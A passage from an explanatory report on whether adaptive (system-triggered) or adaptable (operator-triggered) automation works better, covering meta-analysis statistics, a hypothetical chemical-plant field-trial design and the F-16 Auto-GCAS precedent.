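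In six of the experiments, the automation went from analysing information for people to choosing actions for them, and the average correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. If this holds, the kind of work that moves between person and computer could matter as much as which of them moves it. But the analysis did not code which of them ordered the shifts, so it cannot show whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better.

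### Reviews that did not pool results

In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, a 2023 paper for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues searched five databases for work published from 2013 on. They found 14,001 records, 6,410 of them duplicates, and kept the 44 that used the key term "adaptive automation". Of those, 14 had empirical findings. The researchers grouped the findings by theme instead of calculating effect sizes.

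They concluded that performance tends to be better with adaptive automation, while situation awareness and trust tend to be higher with adaptable automation. They warn that their diagram of these patterns does not show statistical correlations. Their sources disagree on workload. One found less when operators controlled the automation, and another found less when the system did.

This review also shows how a thematic summary can go wrong. Saghafian and colleagues write that adaptive automation helps people deal with certain kinds of stress, but the experiments they cite, by Thropp and colleagues, had no adaptive condition.

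Saghafian and colleagues point to two further experiments that a meta-analysis should consider. In a 2018 experiment where a single operator controlled several agents, performance was significantly better with an adaptive system than with an adaptable one. A 2017 experiment used a simulated submarine tracking task, and neither adaptive nor adaptable automation gave the best performance while also preserving situation awareness. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that more research is needed to tell whether adaptive automation is superior.

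The Army review by Vogl and colleagues covers aviation only. Its abstract gives the period as 2013 to 2023, while its methods section gives 2014 to 2023. The researchers started with 2,555 records, 2,403 of them from a single engineering database. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 133 articles. Most of these were reviews, design papers or philosophical papers that never used adaptive automation, and the researchers kept only 13.

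Vogl and colleagues found the systems in those 13 articles "difficult to directly compare". They collected 40 recommendations from the articles instead of comparing results, and used their own judgement to condense the recommendations into ten. One is that pilots should always be able to intervene manually. A recommendation in an article's discussion section may have no experimental support, so the ten summarize researchers' advice and don't measure the size of any effect.

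Neither review searched for adaptable automation by name. The Army review's search terms include "adaptive automation" and "automation handoff" but not "adaptable automation", and Saghafian and colleagues acknowledge that their key term may have excluded relevant articles. Bernabei (2024) searched Scopus with a broader query that covered adaptive, adaptable and dynamic automation. A meta-analysis of direct comparisons would need a query at least that broad and more than one database.

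### Working out an effect size

The published figures from the gearbox experiment are enough to calculate an effect size for task demands. Berretta and colleagues report a mean rating of 2.52 (standard deviation 0.96) for the 11 people with the speed buttons and 1.83 (0.41) for the 6 with the adaptive robot.

1. The difference between the averages is 0.69.
2. The two standard deviations, combined and weighted by group size, give 0.82.
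3. Dividing 0.69 by 0.82 gives a d of 0.84.
4. With 17 people, the correction factor is 0.95, which gives a g of 0.80.
5. The variance formula, multiplied by the square of the correction factor, gives a standard error of 0.50. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from −0.18 to 1.78.

The adaptable robot may thus have been anywhere from slightly less to much more demanding than the adaptive one. The effect sizes that Berretta and colleagues report as g seem to lack the small-sample correction. With it, their value of 1.07 for the difference in the robot's assembly time between these two groups falls to about 1.02.

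The Army experiment is harder to convert because each pilot used both kinds of handoff. Workload on the NASA Task Load Index averaged 60.8 with voluntary handoffs and 61.6 with forced ones. Calculating an interval requires knowing how much this difference varied from pilot to pilot, which Vogl and colleagues do not report. They do report a partial eta squared of 0.02 for this rating, which is the share of the variance that the type of handoff explains after general differences between pilots are removed.

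With 24 pilots, a partial eta squared of 0.02 implies an F statistic of 23 × 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.47, and a t statistic of 0.69. Dividing the difference of 0.8 points by 0.69 gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. The interval for the effect of voluntary handoffs on workload therefore runs from a reduction of 3.3 points to an increase of 1.7. The standardised effect is −0.08, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.16. Each end of that interval could be off by up to 0.04 because 0.02 is rounded.

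The table shows what happens when these two results are pooled. Positive numbers mean more workload when the operator had the final say.

| Estimate | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Berretta and colleagues, task demands | 0.80 | −0.18 to 1.78 |
| Vogl and colleagues, NASA Task Load Index | −0.08 | −0.32 to 0.16 |
| Both, assuming one true difference | −0.03 | −0.27 to 0.20 |
| Both, random effects | 0.22 | −0.60 to 1.05 |

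The average of the two results has one sign in a fixed-effect model and the opposite sign in a random-effects model. The fixed-effect model assumes a single true difference and gives the Army result 94 per cent of the weight. The random-effects model gives it 65 per cent, because the two results differ enough to produce an I² of 66 per cent and a τ of about 0.5.

The pooled numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, because one experiment is about buttons for a robot's speed and the other is about accepting suggestions from a workload model. A synthesis of the whole literature would face the same choice of statistical model with only a few more studies.

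### What stands in the way

Perhaps half a dozen experiments could go into a meta-analysis comparing adaptive and adaptable automation. Among the others, Hilburn and colleagues did not report how many people took part, and Bailey and colleagues tested the two systems in separate experiments.

With so few studies, researchers could easily miss heterogeneity. If six experiments had 12 people per group and the true difference varied between settings with a τ of 0.4, the usual Q test would detect this variation only about one time in three. A nonsignificant result would therefore be poor evidence that the settings are alike.

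A precise estimate would also require many more experiments. With the same τ and group sizes, it takes about 32 experiments to estimate the average difference to within 0.2. Even if each experiment had enough participants to make chance error negligible, it would still take about 16, because the true difference varies between settings. Several modest experiments with different tasks and triggers would therefore estimate the average better than one very large one.

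Differences between triggers also affect how the studies should enter the analysis. The AutoCAMS experiment compared two adaptive systems with the same adaptable group of 12 people. Entering both comparisons as independent would count that group twice. Averaging them would hide that only the performance trigger led to more workload. The analysis would have to keep both comparisons and account for the shared group.

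Missing statistics can also bias a meta-analysis. If a paper reports only that workload "did not differ significantly", without averages and standard deviations, researchers can leave the result out, which tends to make the pooled difference too large, or enter it as a zero difference, which tends to make the pooled difference too small.

In experiments where everyone uses both systems, meta-analysts have to assume a correlation between each person's two scores if the paper does not report it. The same experiment could get four times as much weight with an assumed correlation of 0.8 as with 0.2. The eta squared from the Army experiment helps because it replaces this assumption with a measured value.

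Publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones, would distort the average in most meta-analyses, and pooling would make the biased estimate look more precise. If the true d were 0.5 and experiments with 12 people per group were published only when significant, pooling ten of them would give an interval of about 0.8 to 1.4, which excludes the true value.

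Publication bias can also create apparent conflict between studies that compare two competing systems. A paper can be published whether it favours adaptive or adaptable automation, as long as the difference is significant. Suppose the two are equally good and only significant results from such small experiments are published. About half of the papers would then favour each side, by roughly one standard deviation. The average difference would be close to zero, but I² would be about 80 per cent, and readers would look for reasons why the studies disagree. The direct comparisons include many null results, so the actual selection for significant results is much weaker than this. But researchers who measure a dozen outcomes and emphasise the significant ones can produce a milder version of the same pattern.

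The usual check for publication bias is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on one side suggests some are missing. Methodologists generally advise against testing for a gap with fewer than about ten studies. Even with more, the plot could miss bias that removes small null results from the middle, because both sides would still look alike.

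Conflicting findings alone are no reason to avoid a meta-analysis. Vasta and Biondi (2025) ran one, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies of partly automated driving disagreed.

### What a usable synthesis would code

The most useful meta-analysis would include only direct comparisons and code the features that might explain why their results differ. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) offer a starting point, a framework for classifying adaptive systems. They point out that earlier classifications mostly covered changes in who does which task, but a system can also adapt by showing a stressed user less detail or by replacing a visual message with a spoken one.

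| Feature to code | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who could order a control shift: the system, the operator, or the operator after a suggestion | Combining them, as Johnson did, hides the difference in question |
| What changed: a whole task, part of a task, a machine setting or the display | A robot's speed and a pilot's tracking task may not behave alike |
| Whether the computer analysed information or chose actions | Takeovers seem to go worse when it chose actions |
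| The trigger, and how often it was right | A poor trigger can make adaptive automation look bad |
| Share of time under automation, and number of control shifts | Either can change workload, whoever decides |
| Failure rate, with the first failure separate from later ones | The better scheme may depend on how often the automation fails |
| Participants' experience, and their hours of practice with the system | Both may change which scheme ranks higher |
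| Group sizes, standard deviations and within-person correlations | These determine each study's weight |

Researchers could not test all of these features as explanations with only half a dozen experiments, because almost any feature would fit so few results. But they could use the table to decide which studies are similar enough to average and to see which combinations nobody has tested.

Meta-analysts should choose one main measure for each outcome before looking at the results. In the Army experiment, the radio score would show a large benefit of voluntary handoffs, while the NASA Task Load Index would show almost none.

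Because there are so few experiments, a synthesis team could ask every laboratory for its raw data. The team could then calculate the missing standard deviations and correlations, and calculate workload or tracking error the same way for every study. The data from the early 1990s may no longer exist, but the gearbox and Army experiments are recent.

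## What a field test would need

A meta-analysis can only average existing experiments, and every direct comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation so far has taken place in a simulator or at a laboratory workbench. A field test would compare them during real work, with real operators, real tools and real consequences. *Make automation G.R.E.A.T again*, which discusses French fighter pilots, calls this standard R3.

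A hypothetical chemical plant can show what such a test involves. Each of its 40 operators runs one unit during a work shift, keeping a dozen tank levels within limits while answering alarms and phone calls. Software always controls the same half of the tanks, so the existing system is static. The managers want the software to take over the other tanks when an operator is overloaded, and they have to choose between an automatic trigger and a switch that the operator controls.

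### What to estimate

"Which system is better?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whose results count, when, or on which measure. The researchers could instead decide in advance to estimate the average difference between the adaptive and adaptable systems in minutes per shift with any tank outside its limits, among all the plant's qualified operators during their fourth to sixth month of use.

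Researchers also have to decide whether to include shifts in which an operator turned her system off. If they include them, they estimate the effect of installing the system, which is what the managers are buying. If they leave them out, they compare only the operators who put up with each system, who may be different kinds of people.

### Setting up the test

Every qualified operator should take part, not just keen volunteers, and the researchers should report how many decline. Managers should not see individual scores, because operators who think they are being assessed may try to look capable by avoiding the switch, or modern by using it constantly.

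All three conditions (adaptive, adaptable and the existing static system) should use the same tank-control software and the same operator display. Only the adaptive and adaptable systems can shift control of the second half of the tanks. The adaptive system does this when a trigger is met, and the adaptable system does it when the operator presses a single button. The adaptive system still needs an override for safety. If operators cancel most of its takeovers, they are in practice deciding for themselves when to use automation, so the researchers should count the cancellations along with the number of control shifts and the time under automation.

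The trigger has to work on signals the plant produces, such as the alarm rate and the number of tanks close to a limit. It should run in all three conditions but act only in the adaptive one. The researchers can then see whether operators with a button hand over the tanks at the moments the trigger would have fired.

The main outcome would be minutes outside limits. Other measures would help explain it, such as a one-question workload rating, the time operators take to answer alarms, and how often they check the tanks the software controls. A manual test in the plant's simulator before and after the trial would show whether operators had lost skill.

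Six months would be a reasonable length for a field test, because operators need time to learn the system and for its novelty to wear off. The researchers would not need to analyse every work shift. Twenty per operator, spread over the fourth to sixth months, would give 800 shifts from 40 operators.

The team should write its stopping rules before the test starts. An independent safety board could suspend a condition after any emergency shutdown that a control shift contributed to. The team also needs a rule for early looks at the results. If researchers test the data five times at the 5 per cent level, they have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive when the systems are identical. Requiring p < .016 at each look reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

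### Assigning whole operators

The simplest method is to assign each operator to one system at random for the whole test. Nobody uses both new systems, so experience with one can't affect results with the other. Of the three methods described here, only this one can measure slow effects such as lost skill or growing complacency.

Its weakness is that one operator's work shifts resemble each other. A careful operator is careful on most days, so her twentieth work shift adds less information than the first work shift of someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of all the variation between work shifts that comes from lasting differences between operators. If the total variance is σ² and each operator contributes m work shifts, the variance of one operator's average is:

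σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the work shifts were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. Their correlation, ρ, multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of work shifts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. For 20 work shifts each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 800 work shifts are equivalent to about 119 independent ones.

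| Operators | Work shifts each | Total | Design effect | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 6.7 | 119 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 3.7 | 216 |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 2.2 | 364 |

Observing the same 40 operators for longer hardly helps, because their shifts can never count as more than 40/0.3, or 133, independent observations. With the equivalent of 119 independent observations and the operators divided between two conditions, the test has 80 per cent power only for differences of about half a standard deviation or more. With three conditions, the smallest difference it can detect with that power rises to more than 0.6 standard deviations.

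Operators in the same control room also talk to each other and see each other's screens, so the researchers may have to assign whole crews to a condition. With eight crews of five, each crew contributes 100 work shifts. Even if the correlation within a crew is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 800 work shifts are equivalent to about 73 independent ones.

The plant can recover much of the loss from its own records. If these cover 20 earlier shifts per operator on the existing system, the researchers can adjust for how well each operator did before the test. With a ρ of 0.3, the earlier and later averages would correlate at about 0.9 if differences between operators were perfectly stable. The adjustment would then remove about 80 per cent of the variance between operators' averages, and the 800 new shifts would count as about 600 independent ones. If the correlation were only 0.7, they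 would count as 234, still twice as many as without the records.

### Changing systems between work shifts

In a crossover design, each operator works with every system in a random order. Lasting differences between operators then cancel out, as in the driving and Army experiments. With two systems and ten work shifts on each, the 800 work shifts are equivalent to 800/(1 − 0.3), or about 1,143, independent shifts, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls to about 0.17 standard deviations.

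That figure assumes that changing the system has the same effect on everyone. If the effect varies between operators with a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest difference the test can detect is about 0.21. Neighbouring shifts may also resemble each other, for instance during a difficult week at the plant, and this would reduce the advantage further.

Changing the system every day is risky because an operator who forgets which one she has may wait for a takeover that won't happen. Blocks of five work shifts would be safer, and the researchers could discard data from the first shift of each block, when she is readjusting. This would remove a fifth of the data but raise the smallest detectable difference only from 0.17 to about 0.19.

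Carry-over from one system to the next is the larger problem. In an invented example, average workload is 46 with the adaptive system and 50 with the adaptable one, a true difference of 4 points. Operators who use the adaptive system first come to distrust the software, and their average workload with the adaptable system is 56. If half of the operators use each system first, the adaptable average becomes 53 and the apparent difference is 7 points. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the 3-point error.

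Discarding a work shift or two removes carry-over that fades quickly, such as reaching for the wrong button, but not the effects of skill lost over three months of automatic control. A gap of a month or more, like the one Porat and colleagues used, would at least give habits time to fade.

### Randomising each possible control shift

Researchers in mobile health, who design phone apps that help people exercise or stop smoking, face a similar choice. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes "pull" help, which a person requests, from "push" help, which sensors and software send when they detect a need. Pull help is close to adaptable automation, and push help to adaptive automation. Pull help depends on the person noticing that she needs it and being motivated to ask.

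One proposal is to randomise at each moment when help is possible, instead of assigning each person to one treatment. In the example of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, each user has a 40 per cent chance of receiving a suggestion, such as a walk at lunchtime, at five points a day for 42 days. That gives 210 random decisions per person. The researchers measure the effect of each suggestion by the steps the user takes in the next hour, which they call the proximal outcome. The distal outcome is the long-term goal of regular exercise.

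Such trials need few people because each person goes through both options many times. Klasnja and colleagues calculate that 43 participants would give 80 per cent power for a standardised effect of 0.10, if people were available for a suggestion half of the time. Liao, Klasnja and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth*, give the method and calculate that detecting an effect of 0.05 would take 155 people under similar assumptions. They admit that nobody yet knows how large effects "in the moment" usually are.

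Each time the trigger fired, the plant's software would choose at random whether to take over the tanks, suggest a takeover that the operator could decline, or do nothing. The proximal outcome could be whether any tank left its limits in the next ten minutes. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a sample-size formula for trials like this, with several options and a yes-or-no result. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, a trial protocol, has the same basic structure. It randomises three types of reminder at every mealtime and checks whether their effect wears off.

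If the trigger fired four times per work shift, the plant would have 3,200 random decisions. With the three options equally likely, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between a takeover and a suggestion, provided the moments were nearly independent after adjusting for differences between operators. Like the Army experiment, this comparison would test whether a veto helps.

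The design can't compare adaptive with adaptable automation as whole systems, because the trigger and the operator choose different moments, and software that randomly ignored the button would no longer be adaptable automation. Liao and colleagues consider apps with a "panic button", which make the random decision after a press. The plant could likewise randomise whether the software takes all or half of the tanks when an operator asks, but the result would be about how much help to give rather than who decides.

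Some moments must stay out of the randomisation for safety. HeartSteps never sends a suggestion to someone it detects driving, and the researchers mark that moment as unavailable. Researchers would also mark emergencies at the plant as unavailable. The estimate therefore covers only moments when either choice was safe and leaves out those in which adaptive automation should matter most. Availability can also change during the trial. If operators who dislike the takeovers block them, the later results come mainly from people who don't mind them.

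Carry-over from earlier takeovers changes what the estimate means. A takeover at ten o'clock may leave the operator more rested, or more suspicious, at eleven. Randomizing again at eleven still gives a fair comparison at that moment, but it estimates the effect of one more takeover on people who have already had takeovers at random. An operator whose computer helps her only a third of the time may reasonably decide that it is unreliable, which would not happen with the finished system. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains that researchers can also estimate delayed effects, but these average over whatever treatments come in between.

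*MCMTC*, a framework for choosing among such designs, recommends micro-randomisation for short-term effects and slower kinds of randomisation for effects over weeks or months. The table applies this to the plant.

| Unit that researchers randomise | What they can estimate | Carry-over | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Long-term effect of having a system, including lost skill | None between systems, though colleagues may influence each other | 0.51, or about 0.23 with good earlier records |
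| Block of work shifts | Effect of a system after a short adjustment | Habits, trust and skill from the previous system | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Moment when the trigger fires | Effect of a takeover, a suggestion or neither in the next few minutes | Earlier takeovers may change how operators react to later ones | 0.12 |

The first two rows assume two conditions and use the standard deviation between work shifts. The last row uses the standard deviation between single moments, so its 0.12 is not directly comparable with the values in the first two.

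To choose between the automatic trigger and the operator's button, the plant should assign each operator to one of them and use its earlier records. Micro-randomisation fits better at the development stage, when engineers are still deciding whether the trigger should act or only suggest.

### Harm that is too rare to count

The managers will care most about accidents, but no test at one plant can compare accident rates. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 shifts, detecting a doubling with 80 per cent power would take about 235,000 shifts in each condition. With 40 operators who each work 220 shifts a year, the plant would need more than 50 years to complete both conditions.

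A trial without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. When an event has not happened in n independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. After 800 work shifts without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 267 shifts.

Because accidents are rare, researchers use a substitute that happens more often, such as minutes outside limits, near misses or automatic shutdowns. If the substitute is minutes outside limits, past records should show that units with more of those minutes also have more accidents. Past changes to equipment or procedures that reduced those minutes should also have reduced accidents by roughly the amount expected. The hardest requirement is that the new automation must not affect accidents in a way that the substitute does not measure.

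The Idaho experiment shows how a substitute measure could fail this last test. A manager who looked only at normal running would have chosen the version that performed worst during faults. The field test therefore needs a second substitute measure of how operators respond when the automation fails. The plant could collect it by staging one unannounced failure per operator in its training simulator, as described earlier.

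The new systems may reduce workload without making the plant any safer. A field test would then only need to show that they are not appreciably less safe than the existing system, which is the purpose of a non-inferiority test. The researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept, and conclude that a new system is non-inferior if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in safety lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

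The non-inferiority margin should be based on how much the existing system improves on manual control. Suppose tanks are now outside their limits for 10 minutes per work shift, compared with 16 minutes when operators did everything by hand. A margin of 2 minutes would preserve at least two-thirds of that gain, while a margin of 6 minutes would let the plant call the new system non-inferior even if the entire gain were lost.

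If the standard deviation is 8 minutes and the systems are truly equal, the researchers need about 251 independent work shifts per condition for 80 per cent power. Assigning each operator to one condition without using earlier records would take 84 operators per condition, which the plant doesn't have. A crossover with no carry-over would need only about 350 work shifts in total. The design can therefore determine whether a plant of this size can run a safety comparison.

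A crossover with 800 work shifts would give an interval of about 0.9 minutes on either side of the observed difference. If the new system were observed to be 1 minute worse, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.9 minutes. The new system would be reliably worse but still non-inferior, because the loss is smaller than the plant said it would accept. The managers should understand this before they agree to the margin. They should also keep comparing later systems with the original one, because several acceptable losses can add up to an unacceptable one.

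Careless trials make non-inferiority easier to show. If operators keep an adaptive system switched off half the time, a real harm of 3 minutes may appear as 1.5 and fall within the margin. The researchers should therefore also analyse separately the shifts in which operators used the system as intended, even though this comparison is less fair in other ways. If both results fall within the margin, the conclusion is much safer.

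### What the precedents lacked

The best-documented field study of an adaptive system in dangerous work is of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up without any action by the pilot, who can override it.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing of the automatic pull-up software ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still have been up to about 1 in 560 under those test conditions. The Air Force approved the software after a researcher named Mapes estimated that every dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft. By 2016, it was on more than 600 F-16s.

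*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of a study of pilots who fly with Auto-GCAS. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a plan for four years of research. Ho and colleagues interviewed pilots about how their opinions had formed and grouped the answers into factors that raised or lowered trust. Pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and kept a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, and activations did not hurt its reputation.

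Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate a pull-up could change how they fly, which would matter in any field test. A pilot might, for example, use the cue to judge how low she can go. A simulator session that only tests whether the system saves her could easily miss this effect.

The study met the R3 standard, which none of the direct comparisons did. But interviews can't show what the same pilots would have done with a system they switched on themselves, and the researchers did not assign pilots to systems at random. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2017) surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots soon after the system arrived and related its perceived usefulness and ease of use to how pilots used it. It also lacks a comparison with a system that pilots switched on themselves.

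The number of lives saved is stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably a later count. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In one case the pilot had lost consciousness, so an adaptable system could not have helped. The count is weak evidence on whether a conscious pilot with minutes to spare does better with adaptive or adaptable automation.

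In cars that partly drive themselves, the driver can take over and the car can hand back control, so both kinds of control shift occur on public roads. Recording these shifts on ordinary trips would give realistic data but not a fair comparison. The car tends to hand back control where it can't drive reliably, for instance where lane markings disappear, while the driver may take over because she wants the next exit. If people steer worse after the car hands back control, the road may be the reason.

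In an on-road test, researchers would need to choose places beforehand where either type of handover was safe, then randomise which type happened at each, as in a micro-randomised trial. At some places, the car would hand back control after a warning. At others, the driver would decide when to take over within the next kilometre.

### A staged path to live use

A field test in a chemical plant or an aircraft should start where a mistake can't hurt anyone and continue only if the results meet criteria written beforehand. Some people may object to any experiment on the operators or pilots, but a company that installs a new system everywhere at once is also experimenting, without a comparison group or a stopping rule.

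In the silent running stage, the trigger runs during normal work and the software records when it would have acted, but the automation does not change. Aricò and colleagues did this in a simulator for 15-minute periods, calculating their brain-signal index in the control condition without using it. At the plant, this stage could last for months. Operators would quickly rate their workload at some of the moments the trigger picks and at some random moments. This would remove the laboratory's preprogrammed trigger and unrealistically frequent overload, because researchers could see how often real operators are overloaded and how often the trigger is right.

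It also supplies the figures for planning the later stages, including ρ, the standard deviation and the number of decision points per work shift. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for a chronic pain app, describes a similar plan. A four-week trial measures how often the app's rules for offering help apply, and the team uses the results to set the probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomised trial. Silent running can't show how often a live trigger will fire, because a takeover changes the workload that set it off.

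**Full-scope simulation with working crews.** Next, the plant's own operators, rather than students doing desktop tasks, use both systems in a simulator of their control room. The researchers can include a failure of the automation, as well as emergencies that they could never randomise in a live plant. Sessions would still be short, and the crews would know that no real accident could happen. If crews miss failures much more often with one system than with the other, the researchers should redesign that system before it controls any real tanks.

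**Limited live use.** The systems then go live on one unit with slow processes and wide safety margins, and a second operator watches at first. The board that applies the stopping rules decides when to extend the test to more units and to night work. At this stage, sessions are no longer short, the failure rate is no longer artificial, and errors have real consequences. The samples are still small, so the researchers may need several plants that use the same protocol and measures.

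Cost is a weaker objection at this last stage than in the laboratory, because the operators would work the 800 shifts anyway and the plant would pay mostly for software, training and data collection. The simulator stage is probably the expensive one, because it takes professionals away from their jobs. Adding the comparison to training sessions they already have to attend would reduce this cost.

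A company with many sites can run a randomised comparison during a rollout at little extra cost. Few organisations can install a system everywhere at once, so some sites have to wait. If a lottery decides the order, the waiting sites form a fair control group, and no site waits longer than the installation schedule requires. The Air Force could have randomised the order for at least some F-16 squadrons. It would have learned how pilots' flying changed, but probably not how many crashes the system prevented, because crashes are so rare.
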